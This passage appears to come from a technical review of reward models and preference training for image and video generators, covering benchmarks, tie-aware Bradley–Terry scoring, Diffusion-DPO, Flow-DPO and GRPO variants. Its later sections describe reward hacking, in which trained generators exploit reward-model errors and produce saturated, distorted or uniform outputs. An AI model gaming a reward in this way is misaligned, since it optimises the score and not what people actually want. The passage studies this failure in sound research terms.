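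| The same, with the proposed remedy | 66.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 | 71.7 |

No earlier reward model trained on human preferences did well in both of the first two columns. The models built on CLIP or BLIP scored close to chance on position. HPSv3 came closest, but the visual reasoning score of the VLM it started from fell from 89.4% to 76.5% after preference training. UnifiedReward, a generative judge, may look worse at predicting preferences than it is, because it had to score each picture alone in whole numbers, which are too coarse to separate similar pictures.

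Su and colleagues first tried standard ways to stop a model from forgetting. Updating fewer of its parameters helped only slightly, and averaging the trained weights with the original ones didn't help. Training the model's probability of answering "Yes" instead of a separate score preserved most of its visual reasoning but did about two points worse on preferences.

Their remedy, CrossPairs, changes the training data. To see why it should work, split a score into the picture's general appeal a, which is its average score over all prompts, and a remainder m that depends on the match:

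r(picture, prompt) = a(picture) + m(picture, prompt)

In an ordinary pair, pictures A and B share a prompt p, and the difference in scores is

[a(A) − a(B)] + [m(A, p) − m(B, p)]

If A's general appeal is 0.8 higher, the model can give A a 69% chance without any idea which picture matches the prompt. In a CrossPair, one picture comes with a right prompt p and a wrong prompt q. The general appeal cancels, which leaves

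m(A, p) − m(A, q)

A model that can't tell which prompt fits the picture can't exceed 50% accuracy on these pairs, so it can lower its loss only by learning to use the picture's content. The researchers made 37,444 such pairs from existing datasets, without new human labels, by swapping colours, reversing "left" and "right", or changing a count by one. They mixed these with 119,765 ordinary pairs from ImageReward.

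The remedy restored the average for visual reasoning without lowering preference accuracy. Part of the gain could come from practice with the format, since the visual tests also pair one picture with a right and a wrong description. But accuracy also rose from 62.4% to 68.0% on MJ-Bench's prompt-matching pairs, where people had compared two generated pictures in the usual way. On a second test of position, however, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 74.5%. When the reward model chose the best of 50 pictures from a small generator, 64.5% of the chosen pictures had the right objects, colours, positions and counts, compared with 62.4% for the best rival.

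### Results on recent generators

ImageReward's test pictures come from generators that are now several years old. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) uses newer ones, such as GPT-Image and Imagen 4. It has 1,000 preference pairs for generated images and 1,000 for each of three other tasks, including image editing. To make the benchmark hard, the researchers had nine VLMs judge every candidate pair and dropped those on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators, paid $85 an hour, then compared each remaining pair. The researchers also removed pairs with strong disagreement or no clear winner, which left about half. The annotators agreed on 95.3% of the generated-image pairs that were kept.

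The table shows percentage accuracy on those pairs. Where available, it lists separate figures for pairs of pictures from the same generator and pairs from different generators.

| Judge | All pairs | Same generator | Different generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 70.4 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 66.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 68.4 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-VL (32 billion parameters) | 64.1 | 59.1 | 71.0 |
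| HPSv3 | 60.2 | – | – |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8 | – | – |
| PickScore | 58.6 | – | – |
| HPSv2 | 54.7 | – | – |
| ImageReward | 54.0 | – | – |
| CLIP | 51.0 | – | – |

These results date from January 2026, so the newest general-purpose models probably do better. The specialised reward models did much worse than the large VLMs, and ImageReward was barely better than guessing. Hu and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on images from early generators don't generalise to images from better ones. Preference training still helps when the starting model is the same. One VLM scored 50.4% without it, and UnifiedReward, which is that VLM after preference training, scored 59.8%.

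*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) exaggerates the gap between people and models because it leaves out easy pairs, which lowers the models' scores, and disputed pairs, which raises the annotators' agreement. But most of the models' errors on it are real, because people agree on the pairs it keeps. In the supplement's breakdown by source, every judge did worst on prompts from WISE, which require world knowledge, with accuracies of 47% to 66%.

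The lower accuracy on pictures from the same generator matters for training, because best-of-N and GRPO compare outputs of a single model. Still, benchmark scores seem to predict how useful a judge is. Hu and colleagues had seven VLMs choose the best of eight outputs in knockout tournaments, and on every task the judges' benchmark scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the quality of the outputs they picked. When GPT-5 was the judge, the image generator FLUX's score on a separate test rose from 73% to 79%.

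### Written evaluations and fast scores

A judge that writes an analysis of every picture is slow to use in training, where it may have to score many thousands. *Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses written analysis only while the reward model is learning. Its task is image editing, so the input is an original picture, an instruction and an edited picture. The method works as follows:

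1. GPT-5 receives an example from an existing preference dataset, together with its score, and writes a critique that justifies the score. For instruction-following, the critique also marks the edited regions with boxes. The researchers collected critiques for 200,000 examples.
2. A VLM processes the same example. One output layer produces a score, and another learns to write the critique.
3. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, which changes the VLM that both layers share: loss = (1 − α) · ranking loss + α · writing loss. The researchers set α to 0.7.
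4. After training, the reward model skips the writing and outputs only the score.

A critique may include details such as a changed background or a missing object. The VLM has to represent these details internally to predict the critique's text, and the scoring layer can use them as well.

The control experiments support this explanation. On EditReward-Bench, an image-editing benchmark, training on rankings alone gave 79.2% accuracy. Adding neutral captions raised this to 82.3%, and adding the critiques raised it to 85.1%. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the critiques among the examples, accuracy dropped to 68.3%, so extra text only helps if it describes the right picture. Critiques that GPT-5 wrote without seeing the score worked almost as well as the original critiques, at 84.0%.

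The resulting model also beat GPT-5 on the editing pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, by 69.3% to 61.9%, when each judge scored one edit at a time. But Hu and colleagues measured 73.8% for GPT-5 when it compared the edits side by side. The new model is therefore better for scoring single edits quickly, but not clearly a better judge overall. These experiments also don't show that the method works as well for images generated from a prompt alone.

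### Error or taste

When two people choose different pictures, one may have missed a fault, or they may like different things. The agreement rate doesn't show which. It does limit the accuracy of a reward model that gives everyone the same answer, but the limit depends on how the disagreement is spread across the pairs.

The 65.3% agreement among ImageReward's annotators doesn't determine how often a model can match them, even if ties are ignored. If every pair splits people 77.7% to 22.3%, two random people agree with probability 0.777² + 0.223² = 0.653, and a model that always picks the majority's favourite matches a random annotator 77.7% of the time. If instead everyone agrees on 30.6% of the pairs and the rest split people evenly, agreement is again 65.3%, but the same model matches an annotator only 65.3% of the time. The best recent result on ImageReward's test set, 66.8%, could therefore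 be close to the limit or about 11 points short of it. The limit may be somewhat higher in practice, because the test labels came from annotators who agreed more often with the researchers.

Asking the same people again would help to separate errors from differences in taste, since errors should often change on a second try, while tastes should mostly stay the same. ImageReward's data can't be used for this, because Xu and colleagues generally had one person annotate each prompt. They acknowledge that one reward model can't represent the variety of human taste, and suggest training several. HPSv3's uncertain scores can indicate that people may disagree about a pair of images, but not who would prefer which one.

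UnifiedReward-Flex, a generative judge that Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026) present in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, adapts its criteria to each prompt. It always compares two pictures under three headings: match to the prompt, visual quality and aesthetics. It writes more specific criteria under each heading and can add a heading if the prompt needs one. For a picture of a child healing a wounded kirin, a mythical animal, it added "Narrative & Interaction" to check whether the two figures seemed to be in the same story. It picks a winner under each heading and then an overall winner.

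To train UnifiedReward-Flex, Wang and colleagues first had it imitate evaluations written by GPT-5.2, including 45,000 evaluations of image pairs. They then sampled two of the model's own evaluations for each further pair and used DPO to train it towards the better one. If only one evaluation picked the image that people had preferred, they treated that evaluation as better. If both did, GPT-5.2 chose the one with better reasoning, and people checked the choice. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the version with 8 billion parameters scored 69.2%, compared with 66.0% for an earlier model that reasons from a fixed list of criteria. The extra reasoning takes time, so a training step for an image generator took 143 seconds with UnifiedReward-Flex, compared with 103 with HPSv3.

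Despite the word "personalized" in the title, the model adapts to the prompt and the pictures, not to the person judging them. Its input is a prompt and two pictures, and each training pair has a single label, with no information about who chose it. One of its published evaluations compares two portraits of a woman in front of a stock-market display. The model scored the first higher for vibrant colour and overall appeal and the second higher for composition, then chose the first on aesthetics. Someone who cares most about composition might reasonably disagree, but the model can't take that preference into account. Capturing such differences would require information about the person, such as their earlier choices, and a test with labels from identifiable people who disagree. Multimodal RewardBench 2 can't provide that test, because it excludes the pairs that divided the annotators most.

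## Judging generated video

Every frame of a generated video can be a good picture while the video as a whole is impossible. *VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a clip in which a rock rolls uphill and gathers speed. Each frame shows a rock on a hillside, and the fault is visible only when the frames play in order. In another clip, a sledgehammer bends after the swing and a broken board appears out of nowhere. A judge of video therefore has to check everything that matters in a still image, as well as how things move, whether objects persist and keep their shape, and whether events obey physical laws.

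### Faults that fall between frames

Models that judge video rarely look at every frame, because each one adds to the computation. Two of the best-known reward models for video, VideoReward and VideoScore2, look at two frames per second. Suppose that a person in a clip has six fingers for 0.2 seconds. The sampled frames are 0.5 seconds apart, so if the glitch is equally likely to begin at any moment, a frame lands inside it with probability 0.2/0.5, or 40%. The chance of missing it is

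P(missed) = 1 − duration × frames per second = 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6

At four frames per second, the chance of missing the glitch falls to 20%, and at eight, at least one frame always lands inside it. One frame may still not be enough, because a sudden jump shows up only as a difference between frames. When the frames are half a second apart, a jump can look like fast, smooth movement.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *VideoScore2* that two frames per second are enough, because most physical faults last longer than half a second. They trained versions of their model on two, four and eight frames per second, and these matched the human scores 46.9%, 46.9% and 48.1% of the time. However, the annotators had given each clip whole-number scores from 1 to 5, which a brief glitch may not change. The experiment suggests that extra frames do little to improve agreement with coarse scores, but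 it doesn't test whether the model detects brief faults.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present VideoReward in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. They found that using more frames generally helped, though they too settled on two per second. Sampling at a fixed interval also gave much better judgements of motion than taking a fixed number of frames from each clip. With a fixed number, the time between frames depends on the clip's length, so the same movement looks faster in a longer clip.

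### Separate scores for appearance, motion and prompt

*Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes splitting preference into several dimensions as a central direction in this field. VideoReward has three. Liu and colleagues used 12 generators to make 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts, and paired them into 182,000 comparisons. For each pair, annotators chose the better clip or declared a tie on each of these dimensions:

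- Visual quality covers what a still frame would show, such as sharpness, detail and beauty.
- Motion quality covers stability between frames, natural movement and whether the clip moves enough.
- Text alignment covers how well the subject, actions, setting, style and camera movement match the prompt.

Three annotators judged each sample. If they disagreed, a reviewer's verdict became the label.

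The annotators also scored each clip from 1 to 5, so the researchers could train one model on scores and another on comparisons. With ties excluded, the model trained on comparisons predicted 73.5% of the motion preferences, compared with 65.6% for the one trained on scores. The advantage was only 3.5 points for visual quality and less than one point for text alignment. Motion seems especially hard to rate without a second clip for comparison.

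The ordinary Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties. VideoReward uses an extension with a constant θ greater than 1, which in its standard form is

P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − log θ)

P(B preferred) = σ(r(B) − r(A) − log θ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

Liu and colleagues set the tie parameter θ to 5. Two clips with equal scores then tie with probability two thirds, and each wins with probability one sixth. If clip A scores 0.8 higher than clip B, A has a 31% chance of winning, B has an 8% chance, and the chance of a tie is 61%. Under the ordinary model, A's chance of winning would be 69%. Training on ties pulls the scores of equally good clips together, whereas the ordinary model often gave such clips very different scores.

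A single VLM produces all three scores. If it reads the prompt before producing them, changing the prompt can change a clip's visual score. VideoReward therefore computes the visual and motion scores from a point in the input before the prompt. With ties excluded, this raised accuracy on motion from 72.4% to 74.7%, while accuracy on visual quality and text alignment changed by less than one percentage point. The visual and motion scores still come from the same frames, so a clip's appearance can affect its motion score.

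To get one overall score, the researchers put the three scores on a common scale and average them. A clip with 1.0 for visual quality, 0.4 for motion and −0.8 for text alignment scores 0.2, which is above average even though the clip matches its prompt poorly. The researchers chose to weight the three equally rather than learn the weights from people's overall preferences.

Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark, VideoGen-RewardBench, with 26,457 video pairs from 12 generators and a fourth label for overall preference. The table gives accuracy in per cent. VisionReward is a rival model described below.

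| Label | Random scores, ties included | VisionReward, ties included | VideoReward, ties included | VisionReward, ties excluded | VideoReward, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 47.4 | 47.4 | 59.7 | 59.0 | 75.7 |
| Motion quality | 59.1 | 59.0 | 66.0 | 61.0 | 74.7 |
| Text alignment | 37.3 | 46.6 | 53.8 | 61.2 | 72.2 |
| Overall | 41.9 | 56.8 | 61.3 | 67.6 | 73.6 |

When ties count, each model is scored using the threshold for declaring a tie that gives it the best result. For random scores, the best threshold makes almost every pair a tie, so the first column roughly equals the share of ties. People saw no clear winner on motion in about 59% of the pairs, so VideoReward's 66.0% is only about seven points better than always answering "tie". The comparison with VisionReward is fairest in the last row, because the researchers used its single overall score for every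 label.

Results on videos from older generators may not hold for newer ones. VideoScore, the predecessor of VideoScore2, predicted 71.7% of the preferences between two-second clips from older generators, but on VideoGen-RewardBench it predicted only 50.2%, no better than guessing. VideoReward scored 72.9% on the older clips, but only after Liu and colleagues dropped its visual and motion scores because those clips looked so different from its training data.

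### A score built from yes-or-no questions

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, divide the judgement much more finely, into nine dimensions and 64 yes-or-no questions. Annotators answered the questions for 33,000 videos, 3,000 of them real, and their answers were 89.3% consistent. Some of that agreement probably came easily, since nearly every clip gets the same answer to questions about harmful content. A VLM learns to answer the questions, and the clip's score is a weighted count of the times it answers "yes":

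r(clip) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄

Here x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The researchers fitted the weights to 1,795 pairs in which people had picked the better clip. Completely realistic movement has a weight of 0.439, very stable image quality 0.269 and very refined details 0.429. If clip A has the first two, clip B has only the third and they match on everything else, these features add 0.708 to A's score and 0.429 to B's. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives A a 57% chance of winning, which a developer can trace to the answers about these three features.

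The weights are a less reliable guide to what people value. Answers to different questions tend to be correlated, which gave some desirable qualities negative weights in the first fit. Xu, Huang and colleagues set these to zero and refitted the rest. All three questions about obeying the laws of physics got zero weight, although a "yes" to any of them correlates with human preference (0.23 to 0.25). Other questions may already capture the same information. The model also answers some of the questions poorly. It was right only 36.6% of the time about whether a clip fully complies with physics.

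All four questions about how much the objects move have zero weight too, and their correlations with preference lie between −0.08 and −0.01. A judge that only penalises faults will favour nearly still clips, because they contain little motion that could be faulty. Under VideoReward's guidelines, annotators mark such clips down, while He and colleagues left the amount of movement out of VideoScore2 because it mostly depends on the prompt.

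VisionReward's advantage appeared on longer clips. On two-second clips with ties excluded, it predicted 74.4% of preferences, slightly fewer than the 75.4% for PickScore, which scores still images. On six-second clips it predicted 72.1%, compared with 62.5% for the best image-based model. Xu, Huang and colleagues conclude that longer clips contain changes over time that the other models miss. But the six-second clips came from the same three generators that made most of VisionReward's training videos, which could explain part of the gap.

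### Each model does best on its own benchmark

VideoScore2 (He et al.) writes out its reasons, then rates a clip on visual quality, text alignment and physical consistency. Its training data consists of 27,168 clips that 15 annotators scored from 1 to 5, with short comments. Claude Sonnet 4 expanded the comments into full explanations and added its own scores. Where these differed from the human scores by two points, the researchers used the average, so some labels partly depend on the model's scores. In a sample they inspected, about 14% of the scores had been averaged this way.

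They also compared the three reward models. The first column gives the percentage accuracy on overall preferences, excluding ties, and the second gives the average correlation with human scores on VideoScore2's own benchmark.

| Reward model | VideoGen-RewardBench | VideoScore2's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 73.7 | 0.47 |
| VisionReward | 67.6 | 0.43 |
| VideoScore2 | 63.7 | 0.60 |

VideoReward and VideoScore2 each lead on their own developers' benchmark. The type of task may explain part of this, since VideoReward learned from comparisons and VideoScore2 from ratings. In a separate experiment, training with written explanations raised accuracy on VideoScore2's benchmark from 32.2% to 39.8%, but lowered it on VideoGen-RewardBench from 54.7% to 50.8% with ties included. So a developer who needs to rank clips from one generator can't assume that the model that rates clips most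 accurately will also rank them best.

General reward models may also miss what matters in a particular genre. According to *Video Generation Models*, AnimeReward's developers found that these models fail to capture stylised appearance and character consistency in anime.

### Rating physical plausibility

Bansal and colleagues had people rate the physical plausibility of generated videos separately from how well they matched their prompts. They used a language model to write 3,940 prompts based on 197 actions, such as juggling or throwing a discus. In one task, annotators saw a prompt and a clip and rated the match from 1 to 5. In another, they rated how well the clip followed everyday physics without seeing the prompt, because knowing it could bias the rating.

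In the physics task, annotators also checked each clip against specific rules. A VLM described the clip and proposed three rules the clip should follow, such as that a thrown ball should fall. Annotators marked each rule as followed, violated or impossible to determine, and added violations the list had missed. Three people judged each clip, with agreement of 75% to 80%. Clips broke rules based on conservation of mass or momentum about 40% of the time, and rules about reflection or buoyancy less than 20% of the time.

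The best generator in this test, Wan2.1, scored at least 4 for both prompt match and physics on only 32.6% of its clips. That result dates from early 2025, and newer generators may well do better. The weak correlation between the physics and prompt-match ratings is more likely to hold for them. It was 0.14, so one rating explains about 2% of the variation in the other. Physical plausibility correlated even less with visual appeal (0.09) and the amount of motion (0.002), but these two figures are weaker evidence because they rely on automatic measures, which may miss what people mean by a beautiful or well-animated clip.

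A reward model that scores only appearance and prompt match therefore does little to train a generator to get the physics right. Judging physics automatically is also difficult. Gemini 2.0 Flash's physics ratings correlated only 0.11 with people's, and a smaller model that Bansal and colleagues trained on their annotations reached 0.37.

### Judging sound and picture together

Many recent generators produce sound along with the picture. A clip can then have sharp images and clear audio but the wrong sound for the event, a fault that shows only when the two are judged together. In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) collected about 10,300 human comparisons of clips with sound, a dataset called VAPref-10K. Each of the 9,146 training pairs contains two clips made by the same generator from the same prompt, so the differences are often subtle. Annotators picked the better clip and then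 named the qualities that decided their choice.

VA-Judger, the reward model trained on these comparisons, scores each clip out of 10 on prompt match, fit between sound and picture, audio quality, video quality and coherence, then picks the clip with the higher total. In the last stage of training, half of its reward depends on picking the clip that people preferred. The other half depends on how many of the qualities named by the annotator the model also scored higher for that clip. If the annotator named audio quality and prompt match, and the model picks the preferred clip but scores it higher only on audio quality, the reward is ½ × (1 + ½) = 0.75.

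The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of Qwen3-Omni (the general model it started from) and that of a vote among seven automatic measures. The easy pairs differ clearly in quality, the hard pairs resemble the training data, and the new pairs come from commercial generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, which were absent from training.

| Judge | Easy | Hard | New generators | All 1,150 pairs |
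|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA-Judger | 76.3 | 66.0 | 63.4 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni, with written reasoning | 63.3 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 57.8 |
| Seven automatic measures combined | 67.0 | 58.0 | 52.4 | 58.7 |

Training on human preferences clearly improved the starting model, but it is less clear whether VA-Judger beats the strongest general models. In two pilot studies of 200 pairs each, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 80% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. These results are close to VA-Judger's, though the pairs were different from those in the table. On the new generators, CLAP, an automatic measure of how well a sound matches a text, scored 66.2%. That is higher than VA-Judger even though CLAP measures only one quality, but with 500 pairs the difference could be chance.

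Huang and colleagues then used VA-Judger's scores to train LTX-2, an open model that generates video with sound. Twenty people made 4,000 choices among clips from three versions of the model, covering 200 prompts. They preferred the version trained with VA-Judger 62.3% of the time, the version trained on a set of separate automatic measures 27.6%, and the original 10.1%. They preferred the VA-Judger version even though its sound was less well synchronised with the picture than the original's, according to an automatic measure.

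This is good evidence that the learned scores led to clips that people liked more. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the human comparisons, because the human test didn't include a version trained with the untuned Qwen3-Omni as judge. It also doesn't show that separate scores are a mistake, since VA-Judger scores five qualities separately too. Unlike the automatic measures, VA-Judger has access to the prompt, picture and sound for every score.

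### One impression or several

Even when raters answer separate questions about a clip's look, motion and prompt match, liking the look may lead them to rate the other two higher. Psychologists call this the halo effect. The risk is greatest when the same people answer every question about a pair of clips, as they did for VideoReward.

Some evidence suggests that VideoReward's annotators did not simply give the same verdict on every dimension. If they had, the share of ties would be the same on each, but it ranges from about 37% for text alignment to 59% for motion. He and colleagues also tested DOVER, a model that rates a video's technical and aesthetic quality without using the prompt. With ties excluded, it predicted 68.9% of the preferences for visual quality on VideoGen-RewardBench but only 55.7% of those for text alignment. If visual quality had strongly influenced the judgements of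 text alignment, DOVER should have predicted those much better. The small excess over 50% could be a mild halo effect, or it could mean that better generators tend to be better at both. The low correlation between text alignment and physics in *VideoPhy-2* also suggests that annotators can judge dimensions separately, although the researchers had deliberately kept those two tasks apart.

There is much less reason to treat visual quality and motion as independent. Some of the overlap comes from how they are defined. VideoScore2's guidelines list distortions and abrupt changes under both visual quality and physical consistency, so a single glitch can lower both scores even if the rater is careful. Averaging the scores then counts that glitch twice.

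Asking for one overall verdict avoids the double counting but hides the reasons. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) defines visual quality, motion quality and text alignment separately but asks a human artist for a single comparison. VA-Judger's annotators gave reasons, but only after choosing, so some may be justifications for a general impression. A direct test of the halo effect would have one group rate only the motion in a set of clips, a second rate only the visual quality, and a third rate both. If the two ratings agreed more closely in the third group than between the first two, the difference would measure the effect.

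## Training image and video generators on preferences

Developers build reward models for images and video mainly to train generators, and the training method depends on how a generator makes a picture. Most generators are diffusion or flow models. To build a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real pictures and train a network to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by the prompt. A flow model works in much the same way, but its network predicts a velocity, meaning how the noisy picture should change from one moment to the next. In rectified flow, a widely used version, the training input mixes a picture x₀ with noise x₁:

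x(t) = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

The velocity is v = x₁ − x₀. Generation starts from pure noise at t = 1 and moves back to a finished picture at t = 0.

### From probabilities to denoising errors

DPO requires the probability of each output, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model. The model can produce the same picture through countless sequences of noisy images, and the picture's probability is a sum over all of them. A deterministic sampler follows only one sequence from each starting noise, but finding the probability still takes a lot of computation along the whole sequence.

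Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues introduced, replaces the probability with something easier to compute. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, derives it roughly as follows:

1. Start from the DPO loss, −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is the log ratio log[π/π₀] of the preferred picture A minus that of the rejected picture B.
2. Replace each picture with a whole denoising path, from pure noise to the finished picture. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its T steps, so its log ratio is a sum with one term per step.
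3. The dataset contains only finished pictures, without the paths that led to them. Adding noise to a finished picture gives a substitute for any point on the path, without running the generator.
4. Use one random step t instead of all T. Let Δₜ be A's log ratio at that step minus B's. Because −log σ is a convex function, Jensen's inequality says that −log σ(β ΣΔₜ) is at most the average of −log σ(βTΔₜ) over all steps. Training on single steps therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss.
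5. Each step follows a Gaussian distribution, whose log-probability falls with the squared distance from its centre. The log ratios therefore turn into differences between squared errors in predicting the noise.

Let D(A) be the policy's squared error on a noisy version of A minus the starting model's error on the same noisy version. The loss is then

loss = −log σ(−k · [D(A) − D(B)])

where k combines β, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. Suppose k is 100 and the starting model's error is 0.200 on both pictures. After some training, the policy's error is 0.198 on the preferred picture and 0.203 on the rejected one. D(A) is then −0.002 and D(B) is 0.003, so the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.47, down from 0.69 before training.

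The loss depends only on the difference between D(A) and D(B). If the policy's errors were 0.205 and 0.210, the loss would again be 0.47, although the policy would have become worse at denoising both pictures.

The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a variant called D3PO, which uses noisy pictures from the model's own denoising instead of adding noise to finished pictures.

### What Flow-DPO changes for video

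Liu and colleagues, who built VideoReward, adapted this loss to a video generator based on rectified flow. A flow model predicts velocity, and its squared error is related to the noise error by

noise error = (1 − t)² · velocity error

A direct translation of Diffusion-DPO therefore multiplies β by (1 − t)². The multiplier is 0.25 at t = 0.5 and 0.01 at t = 0.9. Since β controls how close the policy must stay to the starting model, Liu and colleagues argue that this schedule makes training concentrate on very noisy inputs. Flow-DPO instead keeps β constant.

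To test this, they used VideoReward to choose the better clip in each training pair and then to score the results. The table gives the percentage of cases in which VideoReward scored the trained model above the original, for prompts from the VideoGen-Eval set.

| Training method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the preferred clips only | 61.3 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
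| Direct translation of Diffusion-DPO | 88.4 | 91.2 | 28.1 |
| Flow-DPO (constant β) | 91.0 | 81.0 | 68.3 |

With the direct translation, the clips looked and moved better according to VideoReward, but they usually matched the prompt less well than before. The ranking was the same on VBench, a separate benchmark, where the total score fell from 83.2 to 80.9 with the direct translation and rose slightly to 83.4 with Flow-DPO.

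Flow-DPO also made videos much worse when training went on too long, even as alignment on particular dimensions kept improving. Liu and colleagues therefore trained only a small set of added weights. The videos may have worsened partly because the loss does not penalize errors that grow on both clips.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning is another way to train a diffusion model without calculating the probability of a finished picture. In 2023 Kevin Black and colleagues introduced DDPO, which treats each denoising step as a decision. At each step, the model takes the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, and its decision is the next, slightly cleaner picture. The reward is zero until the last step, when a reward model scores the finished picture. Diffusion samplers usually add a little random noise at each step, so the probability of each decision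 can be calculated with a simple Gaussian formula. Training makes all the steps that led to a high-scoring picture more likely.

In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported that DDPO worked on small sets of prompts but became unstable on larger ones. They replaced its algorithm with GRPO, which compares each picture's score with those of other pictures for the same prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with VideoReward's, made the same change in *Flow-GRPO*.

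Both teams had to make flow models random. An ordinary flow sampler takes a step of length d like this:

x(t − d) = x(t) − d · v

The same starting noise always leads to the same picture, so the policy can't try out different decisions along the way. Flow-GRPO adds two terms:

x(t − d) = x(t) − d · v − d · (s²/2t) · n + s · √d · ε

Here n is the model's estimate of the noise in the picture, ε is fresh random noise, and s controls how much fresh noise to add. The term with n removes slightly more of the old noise to offset the noise being added. In the limit of very small steps, the noisy pictures at each moment have the same distribution as before, but each picture now follows a random path. Each step is Gaussian again, so the probabilities GRPO needs can be computed.

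Adding too little noise made the samples in a group so similar that the reward rose slowly, while adding too much made the pictures so bad that they earned no reward. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) presents a later method that keeps the deterministic sampler.

Once a group of pictures has been scored, each picture's advantage applies to every denoising step that produced it. If a picture has an advantage of 1.67, training makes all its steps more likely, even if only a few of them made it good. To generate samples faster, Flow-GRPO takes 10 denoising steps during training and the usual 40 afterwards, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward.

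DanceGRPO instead starts all pictures or clips for one prompt from the same noise. When Xue and colleagues gave each clip its own starting noise, training on video became unstable and led to reward hacking.

Liu and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator. Its accuracy on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, rose from 63% to 95%. In a separate run, its accuracy at writing requested text in a picture rose from 59% to 92%. Both runs used automatic checks as rewards, not learned preferences. Training on scenes with two to four objects also improved the model's accuracy at drawing the right number when asked for five or six, from 13% to 48%.

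### Following the reward's gradient

A neural reward model is differentiable, so back-propagation can compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. It can then continue back through the denoising steps to find how each of the generator's weights should change. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, and DRaFT both work this way.

The gradient shows which changes raise the score, whereas reinforcement learning finds them by trial and error. But back-propagation has to keep intermediate results in memory for every denoising step it passes through, which Xue and colleagues describe as a particular problem for video. Over many steps, gradients can also shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Rewards that only count objects or check whether a score exceeds a threshold provide no usable gradient.

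Xue and colleagues compared the methods by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise its HPSv2.1 score. The original model scored 0.239. DPO raised this to 0.241, DDPO to 0.297, ReFL to 0.357 and DanceGRPO to 0.365. These figures show how well each method raises this score, which is different from how much people like the pictures.

| Method | What it needs | Memory | Stability | Exposure to errors in the reward |
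|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO and Flow-DPO | Preference pairs | Low: one noise level per pair | Simple to run, but long training can lower quality | Lower: errors come from the labels on a fixed set of pairs |
| DDPO, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO | Any score | Moderate: training can handle each step separately, but has to generate many samples | Poor for DDPO on many prompts, better with GRPO | High: the policy keeps producing new pictures, including ones that the reward model overrates |
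| Back-propagation | A differentiable reward model | High: grows with the number of steps | Gradients can vanish or explode | Probably highest: the gradient leads directly to whatever raises the score |

The last cell of the table is based more on argument than on measurement. Liu and colleagues warn that VideoReward is open to manipulation because it is differentiable, and other researchers have suggested that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking for the same reason. But the experiments described below show that models trained with reinforcement learning also exploit a reward model's errors.

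Developers can also use a reward model's gradient without retraining the generator. Liu and colleagues trained a small reward model on noisy videos and used its gradient to adjust each denoising step, with weights that the user can choose. This improved the clips on the dimensions given weight but could make them worse on the others. When all the weight was on text alignment, the adjusted clips beat the originals on that dimension 70% of the time. When the weight was split between visual and motion quality, they won 86% of the time on visual quality and 93% on motion quality, but only 27% on text alignment.

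### What people preferred

Most of the results above come from automatic scores, so tests with human judges matter more. In the most recent test, a three-way comparison by Huang and colleagues, people preferred LTX-2 trained with VA-Judger to both the original model and OmniNFT, the version trained on separate automatic measures. Both trained versions used the same reinforcement-learning framework, so the difference between them probably comes mostly from the reward.

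Training the judge on human comparisons appears to have helped, based on automatic scores. LTX-2's motion score fell from 0.70 to 0.64 with the untuned Qwen3-Omni as the judge but rose to 1.18 with VA-Judger. Its visual score rose from 2.25 to 2.91 with Qwen3-Omni and to 3.94 with VA-Judger.

In early 2025, Liu and colleagues had people compare videos from the Flow-DPO model and the original model, generated with the same random seeds. Two annotators reviewed each sample, and a third settled disagreements. Their choices confirmed the improvement that VideoReward had measured. The human comparison matters because VideoReward had also labelled the training pairs, so its scores alone could not show whether the videos were better.

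### What over-optimised images and videos look like

Some signs of reward hacking depend on the reward. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied Janus-Pro, which generates a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. When they trained it on HPS, its pictures had vivid backgrounds and unrealistically saturated colours. When the reward came from an object detector, the scenes became simpler, less varied and centred on the object. Every reward they tried also led to distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

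Diffusion and flow models show similar faults. Xue and colleagues describe pictures from models trained only on HPS as "oily". When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a penalty for drift, the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. A user who looks at one picture at a time may not notice this loss of variety, and a reward model that scores pictures one at a time cannot measure it.

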